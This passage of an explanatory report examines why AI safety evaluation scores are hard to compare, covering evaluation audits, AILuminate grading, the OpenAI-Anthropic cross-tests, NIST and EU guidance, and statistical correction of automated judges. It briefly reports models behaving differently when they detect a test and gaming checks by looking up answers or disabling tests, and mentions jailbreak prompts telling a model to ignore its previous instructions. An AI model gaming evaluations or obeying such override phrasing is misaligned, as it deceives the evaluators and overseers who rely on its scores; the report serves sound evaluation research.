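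Reuel and colleagues also used the tool to audit about 102,000 results from the Every Eval Ever database. For ordinary tests, they looked for just two settings needed to rerun the test, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, they also looked for details such as the harness and the limits on a run. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

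Developers' own results had the largest gaps. The audit found 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' records included 17% of the basic settings and the developers' included none. Some of these settings may appear in a paper or system card but not in the database, so the real gap could be smaller.

The audit found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, so readers had nothing to check it against. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, or 52%. The paper also gives a rate of 7.2% for all model-benchmark combinations that more than one party had reported. The two rates have different denominators, but either could be called "the disagreement rate". The threshold also doesn't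 account for random variation, so some disagreements on small tests may be due to chance.

The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed liked the tool, and one said it would save a lot of time. But these interviews don't show that readers who use the tool make fewer false comparisons.

### Outside testers

If one organisation tests every model itself, differences between developers' procedures no longer affect the comparison. Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation test models this way, mostly for capabilities. Researchers take the same approach when they measure many programs with a single tool.

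MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its speed tests of AI hardware, runs a common safety test called AILuminate. It sends each system hazardous prompts, some of them kept secret, in 12 categories, and uses the same set of models to judge every system's answers. Each system then gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". The middle grades depend on a reference built from freely available models. A system is "very good" if it gives fewer than half as many bad answers as the reference, and "good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many.

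AILuminate fixes the prompts, the judge, the aggregation rule and the cut-offs, which makes it one of the closest things AI safety has to a SPEC score. But a system's grade can change if the reference does. A system that gives bad answers to 0.9% of prompts is "very good" if the reference's rate is 2%, but would be only "good" if MLCommons later adopted a safer reference with a rate of 1%. Readers therefore need to know which version of the reference was used for a grade.

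PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process both images and text. Keeping the data secret stops developers from training on the answers, but it means outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

Outside testers often have to use a model through a company that hosts it, and a fault in the service can lower the score. The Network advises them to run a small trial, compare the result with the developer's published score and investigate any large gap. This is a sensible way to catch faults, but it could bias results toward the developer's score, because testers who look for errors only when the scores differ will miss errors that make them agree.

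### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The closest parallel in computing is the right of database vendors to challenge one another's benchmark results, but the AI companies went further by running the tests themselves.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that the tests could run. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, since it knew its own models much better and had different access to them than to Claude. It left out tests involving developer instructions because the two companies structure these instructions differently.

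One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which people had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Both Claude models did better on it than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI noted that this was expected, because nobody had designed the conversations to exploit Claude's weaknesses. Giving every model the same prompts therefore didn't make the test equally hard for all.

#### A gap that came mostly from the grader

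In another test, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, such as translations or versions telling the model it could ignore its previous instructions. An automated grader scored how harmful each answer was. OpenAI's main metric, "Goodness@0.1", measures how well a model resists the most harmful 10% of attempts.

The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. But after reading many of the supposed failures, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from the grader, which made more mistakes on Claude's answers. In one example, a landlord wants to reject certain tenants without appearing to discriminate. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused to help, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants.

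Grading mistakes matter more when a metric covers only the worst-scoring answers. Suppose a model gives 1,200 answers, of which 30 are harmful, and the grader flags all 30 but also 60 harmless ones. The measured share of safe answers is then 92.5% instead of 97.5%. Among the 120 answers with the worst scores, it is 25% instead of 75%, because that group includes all 60 false alarms.

In another case OpenAI found, the instructions allowed the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described an emergency. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct advice. The test counted this as a failure to follow instructions, but OpenAI considered it a success for safety.

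#### What the exercise achieved

Anthropic published its half of the exercise at the same time, and its *Alignment Science Blog* describes the two assessments as simultaneous. It too had trouble applying its tools to another company's models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model's interface didn't suit its tools.

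VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 4 resistant to jailbreaks, and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. This is fairly good evidence of a difference between the two kinds of model, because the companies are competitors and used different tests. The results are much weaker evidence for ranking the leading models, and OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them.

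The exercise may have been more useful for checking the evaluations themselves. OpenAI reported that errors in its own grader had favoured its models. It also concluded that more standardised scaffolding would make future exercises easier, and named the US and UK government institutes as bodies that could help.

### Official guidance and rules

The US Department of Defense made line counts more uniform by requiring a particular program, but the main official documents on AI evaluation leave the choice of metric to the evaluator.

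NIST published AI 800-2, its draft voluntary guidance on benchmarks, in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews each of the draft's practices, which include choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, documenting the settings, reporting uncertainty, considering whether to publish results for each question, and qualifying any claims. The draft treats the number of attempts per question as a setting that trades cost against precision. Princeton's researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they use five runs per task in their own work.

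The Network's guidance is more specific about comparisons. It says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for all models, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to know the most it can do. It also warns that the aggregation rule affects what a score measures, but leaves evaluators to choose and document their own rule. The guidance doesn't cover red teaming or tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't apply to most of the safety scores companies publish on jailbreaks and deception.

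Following the guidance can even make scores harder to compare. To avoid tuning prompts to the test, the Network suggests setting aside 70–80% of the questions for trying out prompts and scoring models only on the remaining 20–30%. A quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 50, which would widen the 95% interval around a score of 77% from about 6 percentage points either way to about 12. Two evaluators might also set aside different questions. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark wouldn't have this problem.

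NIST's newer draft, AI 200-2, moves further away from common tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This should help a hospital or a bank test what matters to it, but two organisations that follow the method properly may produce scores that can't be compared. In another draft, NIST says it doesn't believe that a single meaningful metric or method could measure all of AI.

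The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes. This means that the result shouldn't come from a flaw in the test, it should hold outside the test, and someone else should be able to get it again. Two developers could meet all three requirements while defining a successful attack differently.

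Reuters reported in December 2026 that six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could check whether a company followed its own procedure, as auditors of database benchmarks do. But database auditors apply a common specification, and the commitments Reuters describes don't include one for safety scores.

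### Correcting for the judge's errors

Testers can also estimate a judge's errors and remove them from the score, much as Staron and colleagues tried to calibrate line counters. One way is to use the judge's true and false positive rates for each model. The Network mentions another method, "prediction-powered inference", which combines the judge's verdicts on all the responses with human verdicts on a random sample. In its basic form,

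corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 responses as harmful. People then check 500 of the 10,000 and find 8 harmful responses (1.6%), while the judge flagged 32 of the same 500 (6.4%). The corrected rate is 6 + 1.6 − 6.4 = 1.2%.

The correction removes the judge's bias but adds uncertainty. If the judge caught 7 of the 8 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 25 others, the 95% interval is about 2 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.1 points using the 500 human verdicts alone. The tester would have done better to ignore the judge. The basic method helps only if the judge makes fewer errors, roughly, than there are harmful responses. This condition is hard to meet when testing a safe model, because it rarely gives harmful responses. More refined versions reduce the problem by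 giving an unreliable judge less weight.

To correct a judge's errors, testers need a separate human-labeled sample for each model, because the judge can make different errors on each. They have to draw the sample from all the responses, since a sample of flagged ones leaves out any the judge missed. The correction doesn't define what counts as harmful, so two companies with different criteria can both correct their judges perfectly and still publish rates that aren't comparable.

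The Network recommends checking every automated judge against human verdicts, but presents this kind of correction only as something evaluators may consider.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Companies keep much of their code secret, but anyone with access to a source file can recount its lines under a different rule, because the file stays the same until somebody edits it. This is how researchers could run ten tools on the same Java programs.

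Repeating an AI evaluation is harder because the model may have changed or become unavailable. The Network warns that a host may run a model with less numerical precision or a shorter memory, and that average scores may not reveal this. Developers also risk spoiling a test if they share its secret questions, a problem software engineers don't have when they share a program's code for someone to count.

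An AI model's answers also vary from run to run, while a line counter gives the same result each time. Princeton University points out that this variation can differ between agents with the same average. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, and the other has a 70% chance at every task. If both try each task five times, their results are:

| Measure | Same tasks every time | 70% chance at every task |
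|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks with at least one success | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks with five successes | 70% | 17% |

Someone who publishes only the average hides this difference, and nobody can recover it without the individual results.

Unlike a program, an AI model may also react to being measured. The Network warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test, and that some exploit loopholes, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a check they would fail. Two models can therefore get the same score from the same procedure even though only one did the task.

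Saved responses make up for some differences between developers' metrics, because anyone who has the responses can rescore them with another judge or aggregation rule. Princeton researchers used records of AI customer-service agents' work to check whether the agents had broken any rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy scores didn't show.

But saved responses don't show how the model would have answered a different prompt, or what it would have done on a hundred more attempts. They therefore help much more with differences between judges than with differences in test conditions. Developers also can't safely publish every response to a question about weapons, although they could give the responses to an independent body, as STREAM allows for other sensitive details.

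Developers also have more control over AI scores than most programmers have over line counts. They can choose the test, the settings, the judge and which results to publish. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tested several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their own models' scores with competitors' outdated ones. These cases involved general capabilities, but the researchers suspect the same could happen with safety.

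### The cost of standardising too early

A fixed rule makes scores easier to compare, but it also lets developers optimize for that rule. Computer makers tuned their products to SPEC's test programs, and AI developers can tune their models to public prompts or a known judge's preferences. The Network adds that automated scoring can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score, even if it isn't what they most want to know. An official metric could strengthen that tendency.

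A fixed rule can also preserve mistakes. Princeton researchers found errors in the answer key of tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that confidently solved one of the affected tasks was marked wrong, so it looked overconfident. After the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. An evaluator who used the original version to keep scores comparable would have continued to misjudge the agents.

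Tests also go out of date. OpenAI says it keeps making its safety tests harder and replaces those on which models perform perfectly. This is reasonable for a company looking for remaining weaknesses, but a lower score on next year's test may come from harder questions.

Testing all models with the same setup can also understate what some of them can do. Batzner and colleagues compare two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on a benchmark that has agents reproduce scientific results. For Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. Requiring either scaffold for both models would have understated what one of them could do, which could mean missing a risk when the test is for a dangerous capability.

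Standardization has smaller drawbacks for some parts of the procedure than for others. Evaluators can agree on file formats, version numbers and whether a higher score is better without limiting what a model can do in a test. Common definitions of a successful attack and common aggregation rules would help more, but evaluators would need to revise them occasionally. Prompts and scaffolds are the riskiest to standardize, so it makes sense to report a result from a common setup alongside the best result testers could get.

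When evaluators revise a test, they can run the old and new versions on the same models for a while. Readers can then adjust older results, but only if every score moves by about the same amount. Running both versions costs money and is possible only while the older models are still available.
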